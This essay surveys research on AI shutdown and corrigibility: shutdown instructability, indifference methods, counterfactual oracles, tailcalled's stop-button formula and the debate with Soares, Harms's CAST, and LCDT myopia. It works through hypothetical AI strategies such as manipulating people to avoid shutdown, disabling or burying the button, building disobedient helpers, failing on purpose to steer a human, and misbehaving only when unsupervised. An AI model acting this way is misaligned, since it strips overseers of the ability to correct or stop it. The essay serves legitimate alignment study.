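Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what else has to be true before a person is safe with an AI they can shut down. Their example is a future chatbot that maximises the time a user spends with it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or respond to such a request by opening a new chat window.

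They define three conditions, with a utility of 0 standing for a neutral outcome for the person:

- An AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when the person asks, even in situations where the person wouldn't normally have asked. Any systems it has built must shut down as well.
- A person is *vigilant* if they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue would be worse for them on average than shutting it down.
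- An AI is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0. This condition prevents the AI from making itself indispensable, so that nobody dares to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. They prove that such an AI leaves the person with an expected utility of at least 0. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient AI complies. The person therefore does at least as well as if the AI had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least 0.

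They then worked out which assumptions four methods need to give people control. One of these methods, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), has the AI learn and pursue the person's preferences. Carey and Everitt proposed another, constrained optimisation, which makes the AI maximise its reward subject to the three conditions.

| Method | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
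| Utility indifference | Pursuing the normal task as if no request will come keeps the person vigilant and leaves the AI able to obey. Both possible instructions always have some chance of occurring. Every policy is cautious. | The AI obeys the requests that people actually make, and the other two conditions hold. |
| Causal indifference | The AI's best policies keep the person vigilant and are cautious. At least one policy is obedient. | The AI is shutdown instructable. |
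| CIRL | The AI knows the person's values and everything the person observes, and it controls its own shutdown. The person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. | The AI shuts down when the person needs it to, but may disobey if it expects to know better. |
| Constrained optimisation | The AI can assess all three conditions correctly, and some policy meets them. | The AI is shutdown instructable. |

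Both kinds of indifference also require the shutdown objective to penalize failure to shut down heavily enough. Causal indifference needs a weaker assumption about obedience, because the AI prepares for a shutdown request and so avoids actions that would make it unable to comply. With utility indifference, the designer has to assume that the AI will still be able to obey after pursuing its normal task, which is false if the AI has built disobedient helpers.

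Neither utility indifference nor causal indifference makes the person vigilant. Carey and Everitt assume that an AI indifferent to a shutdown request will leave the person able to make the right one, and they give an example where this is false. In the example, the person prefers a shutdown half the time. Manipulating the person directly increases the AI's reward, and may also stop them from asking for a shutdown when they want one. Both methods produce an AI that manipulates the person and then obeys whatever they say. The person's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the AI had shut down.

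The chatbot, for example, has a reason to flatter users if flattery keeps them talking, even if it is perfectly indifferent to their closing the window. The flattery may then stop them from wanting to close it. Causal indifference can be described as a path-specific objective, which ignores effects along chosen causal paths. Here it ignores the path from the AI's action to the shutdown request, but the reward for flattery reaches the AI by another path. A causally indifferent AI also has no particular reason to tell people what they need to know to decide well.

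Even an AI that meets all three conditions may manipulate people about other matters. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the good outweighs the harm. A separate problem with constrained optimisation is that checking for vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. A designer who had that function could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

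### Agents that are neutral about shutdown, and agents that seek it

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. They suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or cause it to be, even when they have to give something up to do so. Part of the difficulty is that if an agent values a short run and a long run exactly equally, it will favour the long one as soon as that run becomes slightly better. Utility indifference responds by recalculating the compensation for each action. Thornley instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, and to ignore how their actions affect how long they are likely to run. A small improvement to a long run then gives the agent no reason to avoid a stop, because it doesn't rank long runs against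 short ones. In the three-plan example, such an agent would still choose the open plan, because that plan scores highest among runs that reach the end and all the stopped runs score 0.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends a different approach, in which the AI's goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would press the button and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that an AI with this goal would have an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off. *Shutdown seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious, but under this design the AI could still achieve its goal by influencing people's decisions.

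### Oracles scored when nobody reads the answer

An *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions, can still affect the world by influencing whoever reads its answers. Armstrong's forum post *The germ of an idea* therefore proposes making the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads them.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and release would earn it the highest possible score. To keep the oracle from giving such an answer, they score it only on answers that nobody reads.

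Each time someone asks the *counterfactual oracle* a question, there is a small chance of an *erasure*. If an erasure happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read the answer. It can't increase its reward by persuading a reader, because its episode ends before anyone reads what it wrote.

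Let $F$ be the quantity that the oracle has to predict, $o$ its answer and $E$ the erasure. If the score for an erased answer is $-(F-o)^2$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[-(F-o)^2 \mid E] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \left(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\right)^2.$$

Nobody sees an erased answer, so the oracle can't influence $F$ through it. Its best answer is therefore $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. The oracle doesn't know whether its answer will be erased, so it gives the same answer even when people will read it.

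Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

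An oracle scored on published predictions could score better by exploiting its influence. For the same company, publishing a prediction of 10.5 would make it exactly true, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy so that it has no incentive to steer the outcome.

Sometimes people want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope their response will prove the prediction wrong. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

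But the unread world may be very different from the real one. A commenter on *The germ of an idea* objected that an oracle's predictions about a world without its answers become less relevant the more the oracle benefits humanity. For example, a government that relied on an oracle for every major decision would receive forecasts of a world where it had to decide without one.

The oracle also has no incentive to help its readers beyond being accurate. Its score doesn't improve if it explains its answer, warns about a likely misunderstanding or mentions something more important that the question left out. This may not matter for a forecast of a company's profit, but a designer who also wants explanations would need a way for a machine to score ones that nobody reads. People's wishes influence the answer through the choice of question and the scoring rule, and Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict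 questions to those that an automatic system can mark correctly. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is erased.

The safety argument also depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, the first oracle may be predicting a world that the second has influenced. The automatic marking system must also resist manipulation, since it is now the only safeguard against the oracle inflating its score.

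*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* also describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, whose reward still depends on people reading its answers, but which can only choose from a short list. The designer picks answers that couldn't plausibly persuade anyone to release the oracle. People read its choice, act on it and then score the result, and their judgement can be entirely subjective. For instance, to find the most promising research project, they could fund the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice turned out.

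This oracle has an incentive to please people, so it can help with questions that no automatic system could score. It can also make its own predictions come true, for example by naming a share that investors then buy. Its score must depend only on its next answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers that each look harmless. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. If designers trust messages of at most 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, they might ask each oracle for half of the 10 bits needed. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this is safe only if people can check and score the first half before asking for the second.

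## A stop button scored on what people might have wanted

Under causal indifference, people can still want to stop the AI, and they may attack it when the button doesn't work. In *Stop button*, tailcalled proposed cutting the causal path one step earlier, at people's wish to press the button instead of at the button itself. The AI would then plan as if nothing it did could make anyone want to stop it or leave it running.

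tailcalled was responding to Yudkowsky, who had called corrigibility "anti-natural". Yudkowsky thought it extremely hard to find a consistent goal that makes an AI willing to let people switch it off without also giving it a reason to manipulate them into doing so.

### The formula

Suppose developers have given an AI some goal $V$, which may be unsafe. Let $B$ equal 1 if somebody presses the stop button and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, say within a minute, and 0 otherwise. tailcalled imagines two kinds of future. In a stop future, a human tries to press the button whatever the AI has done. In a no-stop future, no human tries to, again whatever the AI has done. With $B_s$ for the value of $B$ in a stop future and $V_f$ for the value of $V$ in a no-stop future, the AI's objective is

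$$U = B_s + V_f.$$

The AI scores for shutting down in a future where people want it to and for pursuing $V$ in a future where they don't. Neither future has to match what actually happens. If people stop the AI, $V_f$ can still be high, because it measures how well the AI's plan would have gone if nobody had tried to stop it.

In the three-plan example, $V_f$ is 9 for the considerate plan, 10 for the open one and 9.5 for the concealed one. As long as the button works, $B_s$ is 1 for all three, because people in a stop future try to press it whether or not they know what the AI is doing. The totals are 10, 11 and 10.5, so the AI chooses the open plan.

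The AI could also bury the button in concrete. $V_f$ would stay at 10, because nobody in the no-stop future was going to press the button. But people in the stop future could no longer reach it, so $B_s$ would drop to 0 and the total would fall from 11 to 10. If the AI pressed the button itself in both futures, it would lose most of $V_f$. It would gain nothing in $B_s$, because people in the stop future were going to press the button anyway. Frightening people into pressing the button, or charming them into leaving it alone, changes neither term.

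The AI also has a reason to keep the button working. It would give up any amount of $V$ less than one point to repair a broken button, whereas an AI with utility indifference would give up nothing.

That comparison depends on the scale of $V$. One commenter warned that if $V$ is worth much more than $B$, the AI has a reason to disable anything that might shut it down before it is sure that people want it shut down. tailcalled agreed that a designer would have to balance the two. As an extreme case, suppose $V$ is worth a million points and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a falling tool hits the button. Removing the button then saves 10 points on average and loses only 1.

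tailcalled also worked through fourteen scenarios, some with hostile aliens, and judged how each would score. A selection shows what the formula rewards:

| What happens | $B_s$ | $V_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does good work and nobody stops it | High | High |
| People like the AI so much that they destroy the button | Low | High |
| The AI persuades those people to keep the button | High | High |
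| A harmful AI kills everyone who might stop it | Low | High |
| People stop a harmful AI before it kills anyone | High | High |
| People stop a harmful AI, but its drones carry on and kill everyone | High | High |
| Aliens hack people's brains so that they want to stop a good AI, and it stops | High | High |

The AI is indifferent only to whether people want to press the button, and it still has an incentive to talk them out of destroying it. The formula also doesn't stop others from influencing whether people want to press it, since the AI obeys a wish that the aliens planted as it would any other.

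### Training on two families of futures

To build such an AI, developers would need a causal model of the world in which they could find the variable "a human wants to press the button" and set its value. tailcalled's sketch uses two models, one that predicts physical events and one that predicts what people do, connected only through people's bodies. The physical model sends information about people's surroundings to the model of people, which sends back their movements. Developers could then change the modeled people's wishes by swapping in a different model of people, without changing the physical model.

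The substitute people have to behave much like real people who want to stop a machine. Otherwise the AI might learn to shut down only in response to a gesture that nobody would think of making.

In each round of training, developers pick a scenario and simulate both versions of it. They adjust the AI to raise $B$ in the stop future and $V$ in the no-stop future. The AI isn't told which future it is in, so it has to work out from people's behaviour which goal it is being scored on. tailcalled describes the result as an AI with a fixed 50 per cent uncertainty about whether it should stop, which treats people's attempts to press the button as evidence on that question. It never learns to gain points by frightening or soothing people, because in training neither changes what they want.

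A commenter pointed out that such an AI might destroy the button once it became confident that people didn't want to press it. tailcalled agreed that this could happen if the simulated futures were very long. Developers could score each action separately instead of the whole policy, so that the AI always prepares both for people wanting to press the button and for people not wanting to, but tailcalled suspected that this would cause other problems.

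### Pleasing people becomes part of the goal

The threat of the button gives this AI no motive to please people, so pleasing them "has to be explicitly encoded" in $V$, as tailcalled notes. In the three-plan example, subtracting 2 points from $V$ for doing what people dislike makes the AI considerate again.

The button exists because people don't trust $V$ to be free of mistakes, yet the design now relies on $V$ for everything that the threat of the button used to enforce. The proposal makes most sense if $V$ roughly captures what people want and they press the button when it fails. They will see the failures, because the AI gains nothing by hiding them.

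The AI may still gain by hiding bad goals from people for other reasons. An AI that runs a factory needs customers, staff and suppliers, so $V$ itself depends on how people react, and the AI still has incentives to please and manipulate them. tailcalled acknowledges this and expects $V$ to give the AI reasons to conceal a bad goal, since concealment is useful for almost anything it might pursue. One remedy would be to add another counterfactual, in which everybody trusts the AI regardless of what it does, but tailcalled notes that trust is much harder to define than an attempt to press a button. This remedy would also have the familiar drawback of removing the AI's incentive to earn trust.

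### Fixing the wish and fixing the press

tailcalled's version avoids the bombing problem that made concealment pay under causal indifference. In the no-stop future nobody wants to stop the AI, so nobody bombs it, and in the stop future people have a button that works. The open plan keeps its 10 points and the AI has no reason to conceal it. This requires the developers to fix the right variable, though. If the simulated people merely never reach for the button but still hate what the AI is doing, they may fetch the bombs anyway.

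*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) returned to treating the button's state as fixed. It divides the AI into subagents that each plan as if something outside the world had set that state. One assumes that the button stays up and another that it goes down. For an AI that runs for a long time, the paper suggests a separate subagent for each moment when somebody could first press the button.

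Nate Soares, who was lead author on *Corrigibility*, made a similar comparison in a comment on tailcalled's post. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works, had considered a design in which a hidden variable determines whether the AI should stop. Once somebody presses the button, that AI behaves as if the variable meant "stop", without taking the press as evidence about the variable. tailcalled's AI does take a press as evidence, and wrongly believes that it can't affect whether the button is pressed. Soares thought this gave the AI a reason to keep the button, but also a less accurate and more brittle picture of the world.

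That drawback is considerable. An AI that believes its behaviour has no effect on people's wishes will see evidence against this whenever it annoys someone, while an AI that believes in a hidden mechanism behind a button may go years without seeing anything that contradicts it.

### Faults that tailcalled admitted

The AI has a reason to watch people closely. Someone who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so $B_s$ is never quite certain. The AI can make it more certain by monitoring people for signs that they want to stop it and pressing the button for them once it is sure. tailcalled didn't consider this terrible but would have preferred an AI less obsessed with the button. People might mind the surveillance much more than tailcalled did, and the AI's objective doesn't count their objections unless $V$ includes them.

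$B$ requires only that the AI itself shut down, so plans it has already set in motion may continue afterwards, as the drones do in the table. In the earlier example of helper software, writing a helper that obeys the button lowered the AI's score by 0.1 points. Here the obedient helper gives a total of 10.9 and the disobedient one gives 11, so the AI builds the disobedient one. It even has some reason to delegate more than it otherwise would, in case something other than a person sets off the button.

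tailcalled suggested subtracting a measure of the AI's impact in a future where somebody presses the button, but had not thought this through. A designer could also widen $B$ so that it counts a shutdown only if the AI's helpers stop too. The disobedient helper would then lose a full point to save a tenth of one. But somebody would have to define which of the consequences of an AI's work count as helpers.

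tailcalled also left open whose wish counts. Taken literally, a no-stop future is one in which no human tries to stop the AI, so the AI could run only if everyone consented. The designer could instead name one person, or whoever is nearby, but would then have to decide what happens when nobody is nearby.

The AI also has a reason to keep people alive, because the dead can't show that they want to stop it. At worst, tailcalled points out, the AI might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

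### Soares's Monday and Tuesday

In the comments on *Stop button*, Soares described how such an AI might behave on two days. On Monday it is pursuing $V$ when its prospects suddenly get worse, and a shutdown, worth 1 point, now looks better than carrying on. It considers frightening people into pressing the button. Then it realises that only a wish imposed from outside puts it in the stop future, so a wish it caused wouldn't count, and it leaves them alone.

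On Tuesday, $V$ leads the AI to prepare to kill everyone. People notice and want to shut it down. The AI locks the doors to the button and explains that their wish doesn't count either, because it has ordinary causes, such as having seen the preparations. Soares couldn't see how people's wishes could be evidence that the AI should stop on Tuesday without giving it a reason to produce that evidence on Monday.

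tailcalled replied by going back to the training. Frightening people on Monday never pays, because in training they want to stop the AI, or don't, regardless of what it does. Locking the doors on Tuesday lowers the score in every stop future, because people there can't get to the button. Those stop futures also include ones in which people have excellent reasons to object. Developers simulate whatever the AI currently does, provocations included, and at some point set people to want a shutdown. If people want one already, setting the wish changes nothing, so the AI can't excuse itself by pointing to the cause.

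This answers the Tuesday scenario if the AI behaves in use as it did in training. Soares had two reasons to doubt that it would.

Soares first argued that the AI has a reason to find out which future it is in, because preparing for both takes extra resources. It could start up, scare people and see whether they tried to press the button. If they did, it would shut down, and if they didn't, it could pursue $V$ alone. tailcalled conceded that the post had explained the timing badly, and changed the training so that people might start out content and want a shutdown later. Soares replied that the AI would then resist an early shutdown. If it expects the decisive change of mind to take about a year, a wish it sees in the first few days is weak evidence of which goal will count.

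tailcalled then proposed that stop futures should include any course of events in which somebody tries to press the button at any time, while in no-stop futures nobody ever does. After more back and forth, Soares restated the idea in his own terms. The AI is certain that people's desire to shut it down follows a path through time that it can't influence. It scores $B$ if that desire ever passes a set level, and $V$ otherwise. He said that he couldn't break a version of this kind in thirty seconds, and called that progress.

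His other doubt was about the move from training to the real world. In training, the AI has only met people whose wish to stop it doesn't depend on its behaviour, although it has otherwise learned that people react to what happens around them. Soares expected a capable AI to notice this anomaly and, once people did start reacting to it, to realise that it had left training. The training's guarantees would then no longer hold. The AI might even conclude that its own actions decide which goal counts, and the incentive to manipulate people would return.

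tailcalled thought a neural network would simply learn an exception for this one kind of wish, because every training episode would confirm it. Soares answered that general abilities reach beyond the situations that produced them. Evolution never rewarded people for inventing condoms. It rewarded problem-solving and the enjoyment of sex, and people combined the two.

Neither of them had an experiment to settle this. Soares's argument seems to fit an AI that builds general theories of its surroundings better than one that mostly repeats what worked in training. But people would most need the button for the first kind of AI.

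Soares also noted that anyone could take money from this AI by betting on whether people would want to stop it once it became frightening. In tailcalled's example, somebody offers the AI $100,000 to do something very unsafe, on condition that nobody shuts it down. The AI would accept, ignoring that the unsafe act makes a shutdown likely.

Soares eventually agreed that an AI which assumes it can't affect people's wish to stop it has no incentive to deceive them about its purposes. He said the proposal had "the core of a good idea", though he didn't expect it to lead to a satisfying solution. tailcalled admitted to having underestimated the objection about the real world, but still thought a stop button could avoid it, since an AI that shuts down at the first sign of opposition has little time to notice that people are reacting to it.

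### A planner that has to learn what people want to eat

Most of the control people want over an AI goes beyond a single decision to stop it. A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (tailcalled, 2021), uses the example of an AI that plans the food for a meetup. The AI should keep adjusting to what the participants tell it, for instance by not ordering food they find ethically objectionable.

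The design is the stop button with more options. The planner's objective has a term for each food that people might want:

$$U = R_{\text{pizza}} + R_{\text{chili}} + R_{\text{stir-fry}} + \dots$$

Each term measures the extent to which people end up with a particular food in futures where they want it. At the start of a training episode, the developers pick a food at random. At random moments, the simulated participants then say they would like it and give various reasons. The planner is rewarded if they get that food. It can't change the developers' choice and can find out about it only from what people say, so it learns to listen to them. tailcalled calls the hidden choice a True Inner Preference. The planner gains nothing by talking people into liking pizza, because that wouldn't change which food earns the reward.

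Real participants object to the chili just after the planner suggests it, not at random moments. One such objection might be a coincidence, but after several, a better explanation is that people are reacting to the planner's suggestions. By the logic of its training, words that its own behaviour produced are not evidence about the hidden food, so it has no reason to respect them.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, for example, that in training an objection immediately follows a suggestion one time in ten by chance, and that people who do react object immediately nine times in ten. Suppose also that the planner starts with odds of only 1 to 10,000 that people react.

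| Immediate objections in a row | Probability if it is coincidence | Probability if people react | Planner's belief that people react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.59 | 86% |

Five objections are enough to change the system's behavior, and real participants could produce that many in an evening. The more reliably they object to its suggestions, the less it responds to their objections.

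Training does almost nothing to prevent this. In a million episodes with five suggestions each, only about ten would contain five coincidences in a row. Even if a planner that stops listening after five immediate objections got the food wrong in all of those episodes, its average reward would be at most 0.00001 lower than that of a planner that always listens, on a scale where the right food earns 1. Developers could hardly tell the two planners apart by their training scores, even though they would behave very differently in use from the fifth objection on.

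tailcalled had originally relied on the planner learning an exception, under which what people say about food never depends on what it does. The follow-up grants that training might produce a bias of this sort, but a bias can give way under enough evidence, and training barely penalises a planner whose bias gives way after a handful of coincidences. tailcalled draws a general rule from this. If developers train an AI on a range of imagined situations, the real situation shouldn't look like an astronomical coincidence by the standards of that range, because the AI could then behave quite differently in reality at almost no cost to its training score.

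The argument shows only that training doesn't rule out this behavior, not that a trained network would behave this way. A network might well keep responding to the stop button out of habit, but the developers would then be relying on that habit rather than on the objective.

tailcalled still thought the stop button might escape, because it needs only one piece of information and the AI can shut down as soon as it gets it, even if people later change their minds. That is less reassuring for an AI that runs for years. People frown, complain and argue with a system long before they try to switch it off, and all of this could teach it that their attitude depends on what it does.

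### Repairs

tailcalled considered judging the planner by its worst result across all the imagined futures instead of its average. Rare runs of coincidences would then matter as much as ordinary evenings. So would every other bizarre future in the range, such as one where people describe what they want in a way that nobody could follow, and the planner would shape its behaviour around those. tailcalled expected the worst cases to be extreme and unhelpful.

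The more obvious fix is to make the simulated people realistic, so that they object when the planner suggests something they dislike. The planner then has some control over what people say and when they say it. tailcalled called this "an absolute no-go", arguing that a counterfactual that leaves the AI partial control over people's behaviour would be extremely brittle.

This seems too strict for the food planner. If the hidden food stays fixed and still determines the reward, the planner can provoke an objection but can't change which food is rewarded. Provoking one might even be a sensible way to find out what people want. But the planner then needs a correct model of how people put their wishes into words, which brings the design close to methods that learn people's preferences. Real wishes also change during a conversation, which a model with a fixed hidden food can't represent.

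tailcalled's preferred direction was to combine realistic reactions with *myopia*, which means having the AI ignore some of the consequences of its actions. For the stop button, developers would run the current policy and see how people react. They would make two edited copies of those reactions, one in which people are more inclined to press the button and one in which they are less so. They would then improve the policy while holding the copied reactions still, and repeat. People's behaviour in training would resemble their behaviour in reality, but the AI would get no credit for changing it.

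Each improvement to the policy changes how people react, so the new policy can do worse than the old one, and the process may never settle. For example, if a group always complains about the last meal, the planner would keep switching between pizza and stir-fry forever.

tailcalled tried to tidy this up with some algebra. Let $u(p, \pi)$ be the score of policy $p$ when people react as they would to policy $\pi$. The aim is a policy that does at least as well as any other against the reactions it produces itself. Such a policy maximises

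$$u^*(\pi) = u(\pi, \pi) - \max_p u(p, \pi),$$

which can't rise above 0 and reaches 0 only when the aim is met. But an AI that maximises $u^*$ does get credit for changing people's reactions, which is what myopia was supposed to prevent. A planner that made everyone indifferent to food would score a perfect 0, because no other menu could then do better. tailcalled recognised that the new formula changes the problem and wasn't sure that it was the right track. The follow-up ends without a repair that works at scale, though tailcalled still believed that objectives built on what people might have wanted would be critical for corrigibility.

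### Harms's work on corrigibility

In *0. CAST* (2024), the opening post of a series on corrigibility, MIRI researcher Max Harms lists tailcalled among the writers he had at least skimmed. He takes a different approach and wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower chosen people, its *principals*, to guide, correct and control it.

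That rules out a separate $V$. Harms fears that an AI that balances corrigibility against other goals will find reasons in those goals to escape correction. A CAST agent learns what people want from their instructions and corrections, not from a description of their wants written in advance.

He also distinguishes corrigibility from doing whatever people want. On Monday, he might wish that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but still not trust an AI to alter his mind. A corrigible AI should follow his instructions and not change what he wants on Tuesday, even if his distrust is unjustified.

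Harms is uneasy about designs that depend on counterfactuals. One example is an AI scored on whether a human watching from the sidelines *would have* told it to stop. Killing everyone no longer helps this AI, but it still has a reason to manipulate people, including the imagined observer, whose opinion depends on what the AI does. tailcalled's formula avoids that by holding the opinion itself fixed. Harms similarly agrees with Wentworth and Lorell that an AI which truly believed nothing could influence the button wouldn't try to influence it, but he doesn't know how anyone would train such a belief. Their AI also wouldn't repair the button or point out its own flaws, and its subagents might agree to build a successor that switches the original off and carries on with a dangerous goal.

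Harms, however, makes people's control the goal, which restores the link that tailcalled removed. A CAST agent's goal depends on what its principals do, so it matters a great deal whether they act freely, and in *0. CAST* he describes manipulation as the hard part of corrigibility. One simple test would compare people's values after the AI acts with the values they would have had if it had done nothing. Harms saw that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. A reader added that it would stop the AI from defending people against other manipulators. Harms agreed and suggested comparing values only over a short period.

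His attempt to measure people's power mathematically also relies on imagined wishes. It draws two sets of values, $v$ and $v'$, at random from a fixed range. The imagined person really holds $v'$. In a simplified version, $f(v', v)$ is the outcome when that person acts as someone with values $v$ would, and $f(v', v')$ is the outcome when they act on their own values. The AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(f(v', v)) - v(f(v', v'))\right].$$

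On this view, people have power if the outcome suits whichever values their actions express. Like tailcalled's food planner, the AI earns its reward for making results depend causally on people's wishes, across many wishes they might have had.

In November 2025 Harms reported that this formula gives the AI an incentive to ruin the world. In the food example, people are equally likely to prefer pizza or stir-fry, and the preferred dish is worth 1 and the other 0. An AI that always serves what people request scores 0 when $v$ and $v'$ agree and 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. Now suppose the AI can also tell what people really like, and spoils the meal whenever the request matches their taste, making it worth −10 to everyone. When $v$ and $v'$ agree, both terms are −10 and cancel. When they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −10, a difference of 11. The average is 5.5,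 far higher than the 0.5 for obedience. In real life people usually request what they like, so this AI would spoil nearly every meal.

Dropping the subtracted term would remove this incentive, but Harms worried that the AI might then respond to an unclear instruction by gathering power until somebody clarified it. He also considered adding another layer of counterfactuals to cut the link between people's real values and the AI's behaviour. He decided to discard the formula, though he still favours corrigibility as the target.

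His remark about that last repair also applies to tailcalled's button. Developers can choose a policy using a model in which the link doesn't exist, but the policy has to run in a world where it does, and nobody can predict what it will do there. Harms concluded that an AI would have to learn to ignore people's real values, because its designers can't assume it will be unable to discover them.

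## An agent that assumes it cannot affect anyone's decisions

tailcalled's stop button puts one human wish beyond the AI's influence, and the AI can still gain by influencing people in other ways. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a much broader cut. Their agent plans as if nothing it does could affect any decision by anybody, including the decisions it will make itself later on.

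"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" proposes making agents myopic to rule out deception. According to the paper, deception is probably too hard to define well enough to forbid directly, whereas myopia is a broader restriction that would exclude it along with some harmless behaviour. The simplest kind of myopia is a limit on how far ahead the agent plans, but nobody knows where to set it. If the limit is too short, the agent is incompetent, and if it is too long, the agent may deceive people. An LCDT agent has no time limit and instead ignores consequences that pass through other agents.

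### How the rule works

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected consequences, counting only what the action causes. LCDT stands for "lonely" CDT. An LCDT agent reasons in the same way, but edits its causal diagram first:

1. It starts with the most accurate diagram it has, in which labels mark every decision by an agent, whether a person, another AI or itself at a later time.
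2. It finds every path from its present decision to one of those other decisions and deletes the last arrow on the path.
3. Each of those decisions now lacks an input. The agent fills the gap with a *prior*, a fixed guess about how likely it is to take each of its own actions, and averages over that guess.
4. It works out which action scores best in the edited diagram and takes that action in the real world.

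In symbols, let $D$ be the agent's decision, $H$ a later decision by someone else and $\pi(d)$ the prior probability of action $d$. The agent replaces the true probabilities $P(H=h \mid D=d)$ with

$$P'(H=h) = \sum_{d} \pi(d)\,P(H=h \mid D=d).$$

The agent's actual choice doesn't appear on the left, so the agent treats $H$ as unaffected by what it does.

LCDT removes only the last arrow on each causal path from the agent's decision to another person's decision. An LCDT agent that writes a letter still expects it to arrive, but doesn't expect it to change what the reader does. The arrows into the agent's own decision also stay, so it can use people's earlier wishes as information. The agent removes arrows only when it makes a decision. The rest of the time, it can learn from an accurate model in which its actions do affect people.

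In the three-plan example, suppose the prior gives each plan the same probability. The agent then assigns every plan the same chance of a stop, one third, which is the average of 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The considerate plan is worth 6, the open plan 6.67 and the concealed plan 6.33. The agent chooses the open plan, like the other AIs that ignore their effect on the stop.

### Iterated imitation

Shimi and Hubinger tested the rule by working through small decision problems on paper. In one they call *iterated imitation*, the agent plays $N$ rounds. In each of the first $N-1$ rounds, it knows which of two actions a human will take and scores a point for taking the same one. In the last round, a match earns a prize $M$. If the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, the last human copies it. Otherwise, the last human chooses at random.

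An agent that gets every early round right collects $N-1$ points and has an even chance of the prize, so it expects $N-1+M/2$. An agent that deliberately gets every early round wrong collects nothing until the end and is then sure of $M$. Failing is the better plan whenever

$$M > 2(N-1).$$

For example, with ten early rounds and a prize of 100, honest imitation yields 60 and deliberate failure yields 100. A CDT agent therefore fails on purpose, performing badly for a long time because this eventually gets a human to do what its objective rewards.

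In the first round, one path leads from the LCDT agent's action to that round's point, and no later decision lies on it. Other paths lead to the last human's choice, either directly or through the agent's own later choices. The agent deletes the last arrow on each of these other paths. It therefore assumes that the last human will behave the same way whatever it does in the first round, so a right answer gains a point and loses nothing. The same reasoning applies in every early round, so the agent collects all $N-1$ points. In the last round it has no reason to prefer either action, unless its prior makes one of them more likely to match.

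This is the behaviour that Shimi and Hubinger wanted, even though it earns less. They describe a second game in which the agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in use, where it is unsupervised. If it misbehaves in training, it gets 1 point and the game ends. If it behaves, it moves on to use, where misbehaving earns 4 points. With one training stage and one stage in use, an agent that always misbehaves scores 1, while an agent that misbehaves half the time averages 1.5 because it sometimes gets through training and earns the 4 points.

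An LCDT agent assumes that its behaviour can't affect what the overseer does. On that assumption, it gains nothing by behaving well in training, and since misbehaviour benefits it in deployment, it misbehaves in both. Hubinger explained in the comments that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that misbehaves in training if it would misbehave later, not one with good goals. Developers can then see the problem and correct it.

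### Approval by a human

Another test problem shows a drawback of the rule. The agent chooses between two answers, and a human looks at its choice and awards 1 for the answer they wanted and 0 for the other. CDT handles this easily because the right answer causes the approval.

The answer affects the score through the human's verdict, so an LCDT agent deletes the arrow from its answer to the verdict. It then predicts the verdict from its prior. If the prior gives the wanted answer a probability of 0.7, the agent expects 0.7 points whichever answer it gives. It is therefore indifferent between the two answers, even if it knows exactly what the human wants.

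An LCDT agent gives the right answer if a program compares its answer with the wanted one, because the answer's effect then doesn't depend on anyone's decision. People's wants can therefore influence the agent if somebody records them beforehand in a form a machine can check, but not through a person's reaction to what the agent does.

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that their agent couldn't ask a human to open a door for it. It could produce the words, but it would expect the human to do the same thing whether it asked or not. So an LCDT agent has no motive to please people, or even to communicate with them, to get a response.

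### Rewards from people and rewards from sensors

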